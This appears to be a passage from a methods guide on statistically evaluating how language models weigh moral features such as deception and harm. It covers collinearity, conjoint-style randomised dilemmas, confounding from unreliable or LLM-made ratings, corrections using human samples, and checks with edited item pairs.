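**Combining features** into an average or a factor score gives a precise estimate of their joint effect but makes it impossible to compare their separate effects. The combined score in the table would get the same coefficient whether the weights were 1.00 on deception and 0.10 on harm or 0.55 on each. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that avoids deception itself from one that avoids only harm. An evaluator who doesn't need to distinguish harm from illegality could still combine those two into one control variable when testing the effect of deception.

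**Residualising** removes from one feature the part that another predicts. The two features are then uncorrelated and both have a VIF of 1, but the evaluator has decided in advance which one to credit with the part they share. If harm is residualised on deception, deception's coefficient is 0.80, the same as when harm is dropped. If deception is residualised on harm, its coefficient is 0.10, with the same wide interval as in the ordinary regression. Residualising is useful for putting logistic coefficients on the same scale, as Karlson, Holm and Breen do, but it does not help to separate the features.

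**Ridge regression** adds a penalty that grows with the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 1.01 for coefficients of 0.10 and 1.00, but only 0.61 for coefficients of 0.55 and 0.55. The penalty therefore pulls the coefficients towards an equal split, and has the most influence when the items provide little information about how to divide the effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the same penalty would bring the coefficients to about 0.30 and 0.75, so deception would appear three times as important as it is. Ridge estimates vary less between sets of items and often predict better. But O'Brien cites a result that, under the assumptions of the linear model, the intervals around the ordinary estimates are the narrowest possible for their level of confidence.

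Maurer and colleagues used another kind of penalty, a *horseshoe prior*, which pushes small or uncertain coefficients close to zero and leaves large, clear ones almost unchanged. In one dataset of Reddit comments, seven effects remained clearly different from zero, five of them linguistic features such as the number of hateful words. The prior suits a search through thousands of possible effects but is less suitable for testing deception against harm. It may push the coefficient for deception towards zero just because the estimate is uncertain, and the evaluator could mistake this for evidence that deception doesn't matter.

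**Dominance analysis** divides the explained variance among the features without changing the coefficients. It calculates how much each feature adds to every possible combination of the others, then averages the results. In the invented evaluation, deception explains 23.6% of the variance between items on its own and adds 0.2 percentage points when harm is already in the regression, for an average of 11.9. Harm explains 42.2% on its own and adds 18.8 points when deception is already included, for an average of 30.5.

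These averages describe how useful each feature is for prediction, and a feature can be useful because it is correlated with the real cause. Even if deception had no effect on the choices, dominance analysis would still attribute almost 10% of the variance to it, so the method cannot show whether the models respond to deception itself.

### Adding items that break the correlation

More items always help, even if they are similar to the ones the evaluator already has. O'Brien quotes an econometrics textbook that says more data is no help if it is "more of the same", and replies that such data doesn't reduce the correlation but does make the estimates more precise. However, the evaluator may need many more items. At a correlation of 0.9, it would take about 630 similar items to match the precision of 120 items with uncorrelated features.

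A more efficient approach is to add dilemmas that score high on one feature and low on the other. The invented evaluation needs more harmless deceptions, like the surprise party, and more harmful options that involve little deception, such as a landlord openly telling his tenants that the boiler has failed its safety check and that he will not repair it.

Suppose the evaluator adds 40 such items. Half are one standard deviation above average on deception and one below on harm, and the other half are the reverse.

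| Set of items | Correlation | VIF | Worth in uncorrelated items | 95% interval for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 120 | 0.70 | 1.96 | 61 | ±0.40 |
| With 40 more of the same kind | 0.70 | 1.96 | 82 | ±0.35 |
| With 40 that break the correlation | 0.28 | 1.08 | 148 | ±0.26 |

Getting the same precision from ordinary items would take about 170 new ones instead of 40.

To find suitable items, writers can draft more than they need, and coders can rate the drafts before any model answers them. Some of the selected items will have been chosen only because of a rating error, so a second group of coders should rate them again, and the evaluator should use the second ratings in the regression.

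The new items must not differ from the old ones in some other way. If all the harmless deceptions are kind, the evaluator has replaced a correlation between deception and harm with one between harmless deception and kindness. A model that accepts surprise parties may still object to a harmless lie told to avoid an awkward conversation. The set should therefore include selfish and pointless lies too, and coders should rate the agent's motive. Reporting the results for the original items separately lets readers compare them with earlier work and see whether deception has a different effect in the new items.

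### Combining attributes at random

An evaluator writing a new set of items can avoid most of the correlation by having a program choose each item's attributes at random. Fränken's and Yang's teams did something similar by using every combination of a few features. Randomisation allows many more features.

Political scientists use this approach in conjoint analysis, the survey method behind the AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, asked Americans to choose which of two immigrants to admit. Each profile gave randomly chosen values for nine attributes, including education, profession and country of origin. Earlier studies had varied only a few attributes at a time, so an apparent preference for immigrants from certain countries might have reflected assumptions about their education. The conjoint design removes this ambiguity by stating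 both country and education in every profile and choosing them independently.

The best-known moral dilemmas of this kind come from the Moral Machine, which asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned it into a text-based evaluation. A program generated 50,000 scenarios that varied the characters' species, social status, gender, age and fitness, and the number of people in each group. They also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

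In one scenario, a car can continue ahead and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A model that spares the passengers might be responding to age, to who is breaking the law, to who is in the car, or to several of these. Thousands of other scenarios combine the same attributes differently, so the evaluator can separate their average effects.

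*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the evaluation to 52 models. Most of them answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios, but OpenAI's o1 answered 5,000 because of its cost. The GPT-4 models were over 90 percentage points more likely to spare people than pets (an AMCE above 0.9), compared with about 60 points for the human participants. Their AMCEs for sparing the larger group were also above 0.9. Many of the models favored the same side as people did but made exceptions much less often.

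The researchers also measured how far each model's nine AMCEs were from the human ones. Larger open models tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. Earlier versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians), while a later version strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7). These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

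Randomisation shows that an attribute affected the choices, but not why. PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, slightly preferred to spare smaller groups. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that this would result in fewer deaths, which was false. It gave the same reason for sparing less fit people, although both groups were the same size. The model may have misread the scenarios, so its negative AMCE for group size may not mean that it preferred more deaths.

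*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that the program did not include every dimension in every scenario. Because the groups in the fitness scenarios are always equal in size, those scenarios cannot show whether a model would save one athlete instead of two unfit people. All the scenarios also involve a car with failed brakes, so even 50,000 of them do not show how a model treats age or social status in a hospital.

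An AMCE also depends on how often the other attributes occur. Suppose deception raises a model's rejection rate by 30 percentage points when harm is low and has no effect when harm is high. If half of the items have high harm, the AMCE for deception is 15 points. If three-quarters do, it is 7.5 points, although the model has not changed. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting all combinations of attributes equally unless there is a good reason not to, and say researchers should always state their weights. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in a real application could instead weight the combinations by how often they occur there.

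### Combinations that cannot exist

Some features cannot vary independently. In the Moral Machine, pedestrians can cross against a red signal but passengers cannot, so there is no effect of jaywalking for passengers. Hainmueller and colleagues call such cases "empty counterfactuals". Their immigration experiment excluded profiles of research scientists or doctors with less than two years of college, and described immigrants as fleeing persecution only if they came from a country where this was plausible.

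Because of these restrictions, the researchers can estimate the effect of being a research scientist, rather than working in a job with no education requirement, only among immigrants with at least two years of college. The result does not apply to people without a college education. More data would not extend it to them, because the question of how people would treat a research scientist with no formal education has no clear meaning.

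A regression will still produce a coefficient by extrapolating from the combinations that exist. Suppose coders rate harm from 1 to 7 and mark whether anyone dies. The set has 100 non-fatal dilemmas, spread evenly over harm ratings from 1 to 5, and 20 fatal ones, all rated 7. In the non-fatal dilemmas, the logit of rejection rises by 0.5 per point of harm, from −1 at a rating of 1 to 1 at a rating of 5. In the fatal dilemmas, the logit is 2.5.

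If the straight line continued, a non-fatal dilemma rated 7 would have a logit of 2, so the regression estimates that a death adds 0.5. But if the effect of harm levelled off after 5, the logit without a death would be only 1, and the death would add 1.5. The evaluator can't tell which is right, because no non-fatal dilemmas are rated 6 or 7 and no fatal ones are rated below 6. The VIF is only 2.3, too low to signal the problem. Plotting each feature's ratings against those of its main competing features would show the gap.

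The evaluator may be able to fill the gap with injuries as serious as paralysis, which coders might rate 6 or 7. If coders rate every death higher than any injury, the ratings for deaths and injuries never overlap, and the evaluator can only report the combined effect of the two features.

Other combinations are possible but absurd. A program that picks attributes at random might produce a dilemma in which someone tells an elaborate lie, breaks two promises and commits a crime to save a stranger a few seconds. A model might reject this option because it makes no sense, or recognise the dilemma as a test and answer differently. Coders can rate how plausible each item is, and the evaluator can check whether the results change without the least plausible items.

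Removing combinations that pair a high level of one feature with a low level of another brings back some of the correlation. If deception and harm each have three levels and all nine combinations are equally common, they are uncorrelated. Without the two combinations that pair the highest level of one with the lowest level of the other, their correlation is 0.5. The variance inflation factor is only 1.33, so the estimates lose little precision. But the set no longer contains extreme but harmless deceptions, so any claim about how models treat them depends on assuming that the pattern in milder cases continues.

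## Rival features that are rated badly or not at all

Adding harm to the regression controls for harm only as far as the coders rated it accurately. If they made mistakes, deception can keep a clearly positive coefficient even when it has no effect on the models' choices. Epidemiologists call this remaining bias *residual confounding*.

### How a feature with no effect passes the test

Suppose that only harm influences the models in the invented evaluation, with a true coefficient of 1.00. Two options both have a harm rating of 4, but one is very deceptive and the other is hardly deceptive. Deception and harm usually occur together, so the coders are more likely to have underrated the harm of the very deceptive option. The deception rating therefore contains information about harm that is missing from the harm rating, and the regression attributes part of harm's effect to deception.

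In a linear regression with standardised features, random errors in the harm ratings and no errors in the deception ratings, the size of this false effect is

deception's coefficient = harm's true effect × r(1 − q) / (1 − r²q)

Here r is the correlation between deception and true harm, and q is the reliability of the harm ratings. With r = 0.7 and q = 0.7, the fraction is 0.21 / 0.657, or 0.32. An increase of one standard deviation in deception would then raise a 50% rejection rate to about 58%.

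The table gives the average coefficients at several levels of reliability, and the chance that the coefficient for deception is significant at the 5% level even though deception has no effect. The figures are approximate for a logistic regression.

| Reliability of harm ratings | Deception | Harm | False positives, 120 items | 480 items | 1,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
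| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 10% | 24% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 40% | 93% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Using harm ratings with zero reliability is equivalent to leaving harm out of the regression. At a reliability of 0.5, which a single coder might easily have, deception and harm look equally important.

Adding items makes the problem worse. The standard error shrinks as the set grows but the false coefficient stays the same, so the confidence interval narrows around a wrong value, whereas under collinearity it narrows around the right one. Averaging ratings from more coders does reduce the false coefficient. If one coder has a reliability of 0.5, averaging three coders lowers the coefficient from 0.46 to 0.28, and averaging nine lowers it to 0.13.

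*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings to illustrate the problem. Both rise on hot days, so they are correlated. In simulated data for 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, ice cream sales appeared to predict drownings.

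They also calculated error rates for situations common in research. In the table, "correlation" means both the correlation between the two features and the correlation between the rival and the outcome.

| Cases | Correlation | False positives at reliability 0.8 | At reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The larger studies have weaker confounding, yet their error rates are higher. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that errors usually peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and become rarer below 0.3, because very noisy ratings hide every relationship, real or false. An evaluator can't rely on this drop, since deception may be easy to rate even when harm is not. In that case, the false-positive rate keeps rising as the harm ratings get worse, as in the invented example.

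Mistakes in the deception ratings have the opposite effect. If only deception mattered, and coders rated harm perfectly but deception with a reliability of 0.7, harm would get a false coefficient of 0.32. The regression can therefore attribute an intended feature's effect to its rival because the intended feature is harder to rate. If only harm mattered and both ratings had a reliability of 0.7, deception's false coefficient would be 0.23, which is smaller than 0.32 but still far from zero.

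Two ratings of the same feature can both be significant in a regression. Suppose coders rate "harm" and "damage to the victim's interests" and understand the two phrases identically. Each rating helps to correct the random errors in the other, so both help predict the choices. In a case that Westfall and Yarkoni worked out, two measures of one quantity each had a reliability of 0.8, and the quantity had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures were significant more than 65% of the time. Two significant coefficients are therefore weak evidence that a model responds to two separate features.

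### Correcting for a known reliability

An evaluator who knows how reliable the harm ratings are can work backwards to the coefficients that perfect ratings would have given. If a is the reliability, and deception is rated without error,

corrected coefficient = (deception-only coefficient − correlation × harm-only coefficient / a) / (1 − correlation² / a)

The correlation here is between the ratings, so it is lower than the correlation between deception and true harm. In the example with a reliability of 0.7, the evaluator would see a correlation of 0.586, a deception-only coefficient of 0.70 and a harm-only coefficient of 0.837. The corrected coefficient on deception depends on the reliability that the evaluator assumes:

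| Assumed reliability of harm ratings | Corrected coefficient on deception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.27 |

Using the true reliability of 0.7 gives the right answer. Assuming too low a reliability overcorrects and makes the models appear to prefer deception.

When several coders have rated each item, a *structural equation model* can estimate the reliability of the ratings and the regression coefficients together. It treats true harm as an unobserved variable that influences every coder's rating, and estimates the error from the disagreement between coders. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression on data from 604 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measured extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists consider each trait essentially the same in both. Ordinary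 regression suggested that the two versions of a trait contributed separately to many of 60 kinds of behaviour, but the structural equation models almost never did.

With only one rating per item, the evaluator has to assume a reliability, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values. They did this when testing whether a trait called honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond the five traits in the older questionnaire. It did only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78. The estimated reliabilities averaged 0.74, so the evidence is weak at best. When a feature still predicts a model's choices after controlling for a rival, an evaluator could likewise report how reliable the rival's ratings must be for the result to hold.

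These corrections make the estimates less precise, because noisy harm ratings leave it unclear how much of deception's apparent effect to remove. In simulations with strong confounding, Westfall and Yarkoni found that detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 took about 200 cases when the rival feature was measured perfectly, about 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and about 2,300 when its reliability was 0.4. An evaluator with 120 items would do better to improve the ratings than to rely on the correction.

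### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The formulas so far assume random errors. A model coder may instead make the same mistake on every item of a certain kind. Suppose it rates deceptive options as more harmful than they are:

harm rating = true harm + 0.3 × deception

If the models respond only to true harm, with a coefficient of 1.00, their choices depend on

1.00 × true harm = 1.00 × harm rating − 0.30 × deception

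The regression therefore gives deception a coefficient of −0.30, so the models seem to favour deceptive options. If the coder instead underrated the harm of deceptive options to the same extent, the coefficient would be 0.30. Neither mistake shows up as disagreement between runs, because the coder makes it in every run.

Shared mistakes also distort the correction for ordinary errors. In the earlier example of a model coder run three times, an evaluator who relied on agreement between runs would estimate the average rating's reliability at about 0.99, when it was actually 0.62. The evaluator would then expect a false coefficient of about 0.02 on deception, but it would actually be 0.38.

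*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how such mistakes affect research findings. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks (such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing) from 21 social science datasets. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts for each task, producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one logistic regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

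With labels from GPT-4o, the model with the fewest errors, the regression found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show and reversed the direction of another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the two error rates, 26% and 36%, to get an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of 31%. For the smallest models, with about one billion parameters, the risk was about 50%.

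Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time. The models' higher rate suggests that they made more mistakes in one group of texts than in the other, as in the example where the coder misjudged the harm of deceptive options. On some tasks, there were models that were accurate, with an F1 score above 0.93, but still had a risk above 50%. The risk had no significant relation to how well human annotators agreed.

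Researchers could also change their results by choosing a different model or prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, report a similar problem in finance and political economy, where changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size, sign and significance of coefficients. Without human labels to compare against, a researcher cannot tell which result is right.

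The 31% error rate does not apply directly to coded moral features. Baumann and colleagues used the labels as the outcome of each regression, whereas the coders' ratings of harm are a predictor. They also counted an error whenever the two regressions fell on different sides of the 5% cut-off, so a trivial difference could count if the result was borderline. Errors were most common near p = 0.05, where the rate approached 70%. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But an evaluator needs to know whether the remaining mistakes are related to deception, and an accuracy score doesn't show that.

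### Correcting the coefficients with a human sample

Human ratings of a random subset of items can show how the model coder's mistakes are related to everything else in the regression. Naoki Egami and colleagues developed one such method, *design-based supervised learning*, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It was originally for outcomes that a model has labelled. In that case, the researcher replaces each label with

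corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of selection

for texts in the human sample, and keeps the model's label for the rest.

Suppose a model rates a text 4 when the right answer is 5, and each text has a 25% chance of selection. The corrected label is 4 + 1 / 0.25, or 8, if the text is selected, and stays at 4 if it isn't. The average over many possible samples is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4, which is the right answer, 5. A regression on the corrected labels is therefore right on average, however the model's mistakes are distributed. The researcher has to know the probability of selection, so picking texts because they look doubtful would break the method unless that choice also followed known probabilities.

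A rated predictor needs a different calculation. Putting the corrected ratings straight into the regression would add a lot of noise to the harm variable, and that noise creates residual confounding. *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of lecture slides, notes that design-based supervised learning also works for predictors. The general idea is to correct the averages the regression uses to calculate its coefficients.

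In a linear regression with standardised features, each of those averages is the product of two variables, averaged over items. The table continues the example in which the model coder adds 0.3 × deception to its harm ratings and the human ratings are accurate. "Choice" means how strongly the evaluated models reject the option, on the logit scale with the mean subtracted.

| Average across items | Model's ratings, all items | Human minus model, random subset | Corrected |
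|---|---|---|---|
| Harm × deception | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Harm × harm | 1.51 | −0.51 | 1.00 |
| Harm × choice | 1.21 | −0.21 | 1.00 |

The average of deception × choice is 0.70 and needs no correction, because it doesn't involve harm. The coefficients are the solution to two equations:

deception's coefficient + 0.70 × harm's coefficient = 0.70

0.70 × deception's coefficient + 1.00 × harm's coefficient = 1.00

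This gives 0 for deception and 1.00 for harm, which is correct. With the uncorrected averages, the same equations give −0.30 and 1.00.

The correction makes the model's ratings only as good as the human ones. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.75, their random errors raise the average of harm × harm from 1.00 to 1.33, and deception gets a coefficient of 0.28, the same as if people had rated every item. If the evaluator uses two independent human coders and multiplies one coder's rating by the other's, the errors cancel out on average, and the average of harm × harm returns to 1.00.

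Researchers disagree about how much a model's labels add to a human sample. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining the two. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. The corrections brought this down to around the intended 5%, but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. With 1,000 labels, using human labels alone had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

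Ludwig and colleagues are more optimistic, and find that combining corrected model labels with a human sample often gives more precise estimates than the human sample alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) supports this with newer models. It used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of political events, with human labels for a few hundred items or fewer. The learned version of the correction first uses the human sample to predict human labels from the model's labels. It produced more accurate coefficients than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On the comments, a simpler correction did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models.

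Wang and Li also found that it helps to keep the model's probabilities. If the researcher records only the more likely category, a 55% probability of "hate speech" becomes the same label as a 98% probability, and the difference in certainty is lost. Keeping the probabilities reduced the error in the coefficients by 3% to 21% with the simple correction and by at most about 4% with the learned version.

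On the political events, however, the uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than any corrected ones. Correction removes bias but adds noise from the small human sample, and when a model makes few mistakes, the noise can add more error than the correction removes. The evaluator can't know in advance whether correction will reduce the error, and only the corrected analysis gives intervals that allow for the coder's mistakes.

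All these results concern labelled outcomes. In any case, a few people can rate every option in 120 dilemmas in a day or two. Correcting a model's ratings becomes worthwhile when an evaluation has thousands of items.

### Three imperfect coders and no gold standard

Sometimes nobody can supply accurate human ratings. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method for this case that uses at least three imperfect coders, such as three different language models. The method works for features with separate categories, such as whether an option breaks a promise, and the feature can be a predictor or an outcome.

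The method needs three coders because two don't supply enough data to estimate all the unknowns. Suppose the coders' mistakes are unrelated once one knows whether an option really breaks a promise. The evaluator then has to estimate the true share of options that break a promise and two error rates for each coder: how often it misses a broken promise, and how often it reports one that isn't there. Two coders give five unknowns, but their answers can form only four patterns (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers. Three coders give seven unknowns and eight patterns, which supply seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns. The evaluator must also assume that the coders are right more often than wrong, because otherwise swapping the true "yes" and "no" labels would fit the data equally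 well.

Majority voting uses the same ratings but treats the winning answer as correct. Egami and Shin point out that this can bias the regression even if more than 90% of the answers are correct. Putting the estimated true labels into the regression is not enough to remove the bias either. Their method estimates how often each coder makes each kind of mistake, then adjusts the regression's equations so that small errors in those estimates have little effect on the coefficients.

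The method's weak point is its assumption that the coders make unrelated mistakes. A dilemma with an ambiguous promise may confuse every model, and models trained on similar text may all overlook an implied promise. If all three coders make the same mistake, their agreement counts as evidence that they are right. Egami and Shin therefore require mistakes to be unrelated only among texts with similar numerical summaries, which capture properties such as length and difficulty. All the coders can then do badly on difficult texts, as long as the summaries reflect what makes those texts difficult. To make the assumption more plausible, Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and giving each one randomly chosen prompts.

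With more than three coders, the evaluator can test part of the assumption. Four coders supply 15 independent numbers for estimating nine unknowns, so the data may contradict the statistical model. The test would still miss a mistake that every coder makes in the same way, because it looks the same as a true label. The method also relies on large samples, and 120 items are too few to estimate how error rates vary between texts. Egami and Shin present it as a complement to human ratings, since it makes assumptions about the model's mistakes, while the approach based on human ratings needs accurate labels.

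### Features of the wording and format

No correction helps with a feature that nobody rated. For language models, such features include wording details that most people would consider irrelevant to the moral question.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases in how models answer moral dilemmas. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, and rewording a question so that "no" stood for the opposite choice could flip a model's decision. The models also had a stronger *omission bias* than people, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The researchers compared models with and without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and traced both biases to that training.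 Later models may have weaker or different biases, so an evaluator needs to test for biases in the models under evaluation.

The effect of such a bias on the regression depends on whether the wording differs between items. Suppose a preference for "no" adds 0.5 to the logit of rejection when "no" means rejecting option A, and subtracts 0.5 when it means accepting it. If "no" means rejection in 70% of the highly deceptive items but only 30% of the mildly deceptive ones, the bias raises the average logit of rejection for the highly deceptive items by 0.40 relative to the mildly deceptive ones. The phrasing of the questions would then make the models appear to object to deception.

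If "no" means rejection in every item, the bias toward "no" adds 0.5 to every logit of rejection. The constant in the regression absorbs this, so the coefficient on deception stays the same. But the rejection rate for a typical item rises from 50% to 62%, so a claim that the models reject most deceptive options could depend entirely on the phrasing.

Omission bias can also confound the results. If the most deceptive options are outright lies and the mildest are cases of keeping quiet, a model that avoids acting will seem to avoid deception. Coders can rate whether each option involves an act, and the evaluator can add that rating to the regression.

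A property that is the same for every item can also change how much the features matter, as Yang and colleagues found when they gave Llama 3.2 90B dilemmas as pictures. A text-only evaluation could have correctly estimated the effect of the number of lives at stake for text, but that estimate could still have been wrong for pictures. Coding the features of individual items would not have revealed this, because all the items had the same format.

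The evaluator can deal with both problems by balancing the wording within each item, as with the order of the options. "No" would mean rejecting option A in half of each model's answers and accepting it in the other half, and the equation would include a term for the phrasing. The evaluator can also let the coefficient on deception differ between phrasings. If it is 0.50 with one and 0.05 with the other, an average would hide that difference, which is the most important result.

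### Looking for missing features

The items that the regression predicts worst can suggest features that nobody thought to rate. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used this idea in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* to study human judgments from the Moral Machine. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices and compared its predictions with those of a simple, interpretable model. They looked for a pattern in the cases where the two models disagreed most, added a feature to the simple model to represent it, and repeated the process. The network helped because it learned regularities from the whole dataset, whereas the largest gaps between a simple model and individual human choices may just be noise.

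The invented evaluation does not need a neural network, since 60 answers per item give a fairly precise rejection rate. The evaluator can sort the dilemmas by their item intercepts and read the ten highest and the ten lowest. If seven of the ten highest mention medication and none of the ten lowest do, medication is worth rating. Coders who have not seen the intercepts should then rate it in all 120 items, because the evaluator noticed it only in the extreme ones. A feature found this way also needs a test on new items, for the same reason as one that a language model proposes after seeing the answers.

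This search is least likely to find the features that matter most, because only the part of an unrated rival's effect that deception does not predict remains in the item intercepts. If the rival correlates at 0.7 with deception, that part has a standard deviation 71% as large as the full effect's. At a correlation of 0.95, this falls to 31%, and the pattern may be too faint to notice.

### How strong an unrated rival would have to be

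An evaluator who has run out of ideas can still calculate how strong a missing feature would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a new version of the invented evaluation gives deception a coefficient of 0.50 when harm is in the equation, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The item intercepts again have a standard deviation of 1.25. An unrated rival would add approximately this amount to deception's coefficient:

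bias = 1.25 × √s × ρ / (0.71 × √(1 − ρ²))

In this formula, s is the share of the variance in the item intercepts that the rival could explain, ρ is the correlation between the rival and deception among equally harmful items, and 0.71 is the standard deviation of deception among those items. The statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a general version of this calculation in 2020.

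| Correlation with deception among equally harmful items | Share needed to reduce the coefficient to zero | Share needed to make it nonsignificant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 0.3% |

A rival feature that is weakly correlated with deception would have to explain nearly all the remaining differences between items to account for deception's whole coefficient. A rival whose correlation with deception is 0.7 would need to explain only 8% of them. If the evaluator had never rated harm, harm would have been a rival with that correlation, and it would have explained about 25% of the variance in the item intercepts. A second rival like harm would therefore be more than enough to account for the whole coefficient.

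Statistical significance is much easier to overturn. The interval starts at 0.10, so a bias of 0.10 would bring its lower end to zero, and a rival feature that explains 1% of the variance could produce that bias. An evaluator can reasonably argue that coders are unlikely to have missed another feature as important as harm, but it is much harder to argue that they missed nothing, so a barely significant coefficient should count for little.

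### Confirming the result with edited pairs

The strongest check on a surviving feature is to change it directly. The evaluator writes a second version of some of the original items, making each more or less deceptive but equally harmful. In the surprise party dilemma, for instance, the assistant could refuse to tell the employee what the meeting is about instead of calling it a budget meeting. In the boiler dilemma, the harm is easier to change. The boiler could fail its check because of a faulty indicator light or because it leaks carbon monoxide, and the lie would be the same.

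Coders should rate both versions without knowing which is the original. If the more deceptive version of an item also gets a higher harm rating, the edit has failed to isolate deception. The evaluator then compares the models' answers to the two versions. As in Sauter and Schirmer's comparisons, any property that both versions share cancels out, even if nobody has rated it.

Because the item intercepts cancel out too, a small number of pairs can be informative. Suppose each version gets 60 roughly independent answers, and the effect of one standard deviation of deception varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Thirty pairs whose two versions differ by one standard deviation of deception would then give a 95% interval of about ±0.22 logits, compared with ±0.40 from the regression on 120 items. If the models tend to repeat their answers, the interval will be wider.

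The set should also contain pairs in which an edit of similar length changes no moral feature, such as an edit that mentions the colour of the boiler. Without these pairs, a shift in the rejection rate could be a response to any added text. If irrelevant edits move the rate by four percentage points, a deception edit that moves it by five is weak evidence that the model is responding to deception.

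The regression may give deception a coefficient of 0.50 even though editing it in the pairs makes no difference to the model's choices. The most likely explanation is residual confounding, but the items suitable for editing may also be unusual. They are often the ones in which the agent still has a reason to lie after the harm is removed, and models may treat those lies more leniently. The evaluator can test this by refitting the regression with a separate deception coefficient for the edited items. If that coefficient is still about 0.50, the choice of items does not explain the disagreement, and the evaluator should trust the pairs.
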